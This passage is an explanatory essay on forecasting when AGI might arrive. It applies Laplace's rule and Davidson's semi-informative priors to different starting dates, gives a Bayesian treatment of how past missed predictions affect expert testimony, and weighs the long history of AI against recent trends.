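| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 10/81 = 12% | 71 years |
| 1986, backpropagation becomes popular | 40 | 10/51 = 20% | 41 years |
| 2012, Hinton's team wins the image contest | 14 | 10/25 = 40% | 15 years |
| 2020, OpenAI releases the language model GPT-3 | 6 | 10/17 = 59% | 7 years |

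The last column shows why the answer depends on the starting date. Laplace's rule always gives about an even chance that people will have to wait at least as long again as they already have. Someone who starts the clock later counts fewer failures, so the estimated wait is shorter.

The calculation does not depend on how good AI has become. A project that began in 2012 to build a perpetual motion machine would also get a 40 per cent chance of success within ten years. A forecaster who starts the calculation in 2012 has to argue that earlier failures have no bearing on the chances since. That argument is reasonable, because researchers before 2012 did not have the computers and data to train large networks.

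But people in earlier booms could have made the same argument. In 1984, an enthusiast for expert systems could have started the count in 1980, because useful products had finally arrived. After four years without AGI, Laplace's rule would have given a 67 per cent chance of AGI by 1994. Forecasters can choose a new starting date in each boom, and the most recent date always gives the highest probability.

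### Davidson's refinement

Davidson thought Laplace's rule was much too optimistic about the first years of a project. In 1956 it would have given an even chance of AGI within one year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long one attempt lasts. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the ten-year chance to 99 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed their own correction for naive uses of the rule in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*.

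Davidson chose the chance of success in the first year by looking at other projects, instead of setting it at one half. If that chance is 1/N and we keep Laplace's single imaginary success, then after n failures the chance of success is 1/(N + n) in the next year and m/(N + n + m − 1) within the next m years. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

To choose N, he considered groups of cases that resemble AGI in some way. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years to complete. The typical wait for an ambitious goal is probably longer, because the list leaves out goals that nobody has reached. He also considered technologies that had transformed work and society, and how long mathematicians took to settle famous conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative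 priors over AI timelines”* (2022).

Davidson settled on 1/300 as his central value, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. A first-year chance of 1/300 means a 25 per cent chance of success within a century and an even chance within 299 years. He described all his arguments for these values as fairly weak. (Epoch AI's summary gives his first-year chance as 4 per cent, but that is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.)

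The next table uses his formula for the ten years after 2026.

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the first-year chance of AGI is low, the starting date hardly matters, because 56 extra years of failure make little difference to someone who already expected to wait centuries. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the 70 years of failure since 1956 reduce the chance for the next year only to 1/370. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving soon. Someone whose estimate is very low must have started with most of that pessimism.

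Davidson also questioned counting years, since far more people and computing power go into AI now than in 1960. In another version, each 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system counts as one attempt, so a tenfold increase is about 231 attempts, however long it takes. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent when he counted years, 8 per cent when he counted increases in researchers' total working time, and 15 per cent when he counted increases in computing power. He combined these, with some weight on the possibility that AGI can't be built at all, and arrived at about 8 per cent. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent.

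His method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. By 2026 the omission may make them too low. When the formula counts only years, it gives the same answer today as it would if researchers had made no progress since the General Problem Solver.

### What missed dates do to testimony

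Laplace's rule takes into account that nobody has built AGI, but not that experts kept expecting it. Their failed forecasts matter when deciding how much to believe the next expert who says AGI is near.

Suppose a listener puts the chance that AGI is near at 20 per cent, and leading experts then say it is coming soon. Suppose they would say this 90 per cent of the time if AGI were near and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. In 100 such situations, AGI would be near in 20, and experts would say "soon" in 18 of those. They would also say it in 48 of the 80 in which AGI was not near. AGI is therefore near in 18 of the 66 cases in which they say "soon", or 27 per cent.

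The result depends heavily on how often experts raise false alarms. In the table, the probability that experts raise an alarm when AGI is near stays at 0.9, and only the probability of a false alarm changes.

| Chance that experts say "soon" when AGI is not near | Chance that AGI is near, once they have said it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 20% |

A long record of missed dates is evidence that false alarms are common, so it supports using a lower row of the table. In the last row, experts are equally likely to say "soon" whether or not AGI is near, so the announcement is uninformative and the estimate stays at 20 per cent. A poor record does not by itself make AGI less likely. The announcement would count against AGI only if experts said "soon" *less* often when AGI is near than when it is not, and nobody has shown that they do.

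We can't estimate the 0.9, the probability that experts would predict AGI soon if it were near, from history because nobody has yet observed what experts say in that situation. We can only roughly estimate the rate of false alarms, which depends on which experts are asked. Simon and Minsky both expected dramatic results within a generation, but only about a quarter of the researchers in the 1972 survey expected human-level machines within 20 years. An early date from a typical researcher in an anonymous survey is therefore probably better evidence than the same date from someone famous for predicting early dates.

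Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. If each expert has a 0.9 chance of saying "soon" when it is true and a 0.6 chance when it is false, ten experts saying it independently should raise a listener's estimate from 20 per cent to 94 per cent. If nine of them were repeating the tenth, the estimate should rise only to 27 per cent. Real experts fall between these extremes because they read the same papers and talk to each other, and the social circles Muehlhauser describes are a reason to think many published forecasts are closer to the second.

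A sceptic's record should be judged by the same standard as an enthusiast's. Someone who has said "not soon" every year since 1956 has been right so far. But if that person would also say it the year before AGI arrived, the statement is no more informative than an enthusiast's yearly promise. Listeners learn more from people who change their answer, such as an enthusiast who moves a predicted date later or a sceptic who moves one earlier.

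### The whole history or recent trends

The listener in that example started from 20 per cent, a figure that needs a basis. The basis could be the whole history of AI or the measured progress of recent years. Choosing between them means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to which one compares the present.

The main argument for using the whole history is that it leaves less room for picking convenient cases. In the 1950s, the 1980s and the 2010s, enthusiasts had real successes and reasons to think their methods had overcome the problems of earlier ones. They were often right about those problems but could not foresee the next ones. Relying on trends would not have prevented their mistakes. Moravec's trend in computing speed held up, but the step from speed to intelligence was a guess.

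However, the history contains less evidence than its length suggests, because seventy years of research were not seventy separate attempts. If each boom counts as one attempt, search programs and expert systems were two failures, and Laplace's rule gives the present boom a one in four chance of leading to AGI. Counting the perceptron as a third failure lowers the chance to one in five. These chances apply to a whole boom rather than the next ten years, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures. But they show that the record doesn't imply any particular probability, because the estimate depends on how attempts are counted.

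The case for relying on recent trends is that most of the old failures can be explained by the weakness of early computers. The IBM 701, which one of the Dartmouth organizers had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, anyone who expected to build AI on such machines was assuming that the brain wastes most of its processing. People would have failed to build AGI with 9 kilobytes whether or not it was possible with today's computers, so their failure is hardly evidence about today's chances. Recent measurements, many of them made by outside testers, describe systems that exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert would probably have predicted benchmark results more accurately by giving such measurements more weight.

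The disagreement is ultimately about what AGI still requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which is progress that more work and money reliably produce, and "insight", which is progress that needs a new idea. People can forecast grind fairly well, and Armstrong and Sotala's best example is the steady improvement of computer chips. Insight is much harder to forecast. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and they rarely predict when someone will succeed. Recent trends are the better guide if AGI requires only more computing power, data and engineering, but if it needs an idea that nobody has had, those trends may flatten before they reach AGI, and the long history of failed forecasts is a better guide.

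Much of the progress in AI since 2012 came from training larger networks on more data, but some came from new methods, such as rewarding a model for correct final answers. A large, well-funded field may produce new ideas at a fairly regular rate, in which case progress that depends on them would look as steady as progress from routine work. That has arguably been happening in deep learning, but it doesn't guarantee that the next idea will be as easy to find.

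A forecaster can also combine both kinds of evidence, starting from the history and adjusting for the measurements. Suppose that results like those of 2026 are four times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. The number four is only an illustration, since nobody has a good way to measure this ratio. A forecaster who starts from Laplace's 12 per cent would then reach 36 per cent, and one who starts from 2.6 per cent, the figure for Davidson's central value, would reach about 10 per cent.

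Starting from the 40 per cent that comes from counting since 2012 would give 73 per cent, but this probably counts deep learning's success twice. That success is the main reason for starting in 2012, and it is also the reason for raising the estimate above 40 per cent.

Measured trends deserve most of the weight in forecasts about the next year or two, for tasks similar to those in the tests. They deserve less in forecasts of a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work, because those forecasts extend the trends to tasks nobody has measured. Earlier forecasters went wrong at this step, so the whole history is relevant to it, even though the old computers were tiny. That history is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive within a few years, but it gives little support to anyone who is nearly certain that it won't. Even the count from 1956 gives AGI about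 one chance in eight of arriving within ten years, and Davidson's much lower figures come mainly from his assumption that such projects usually take centuries.
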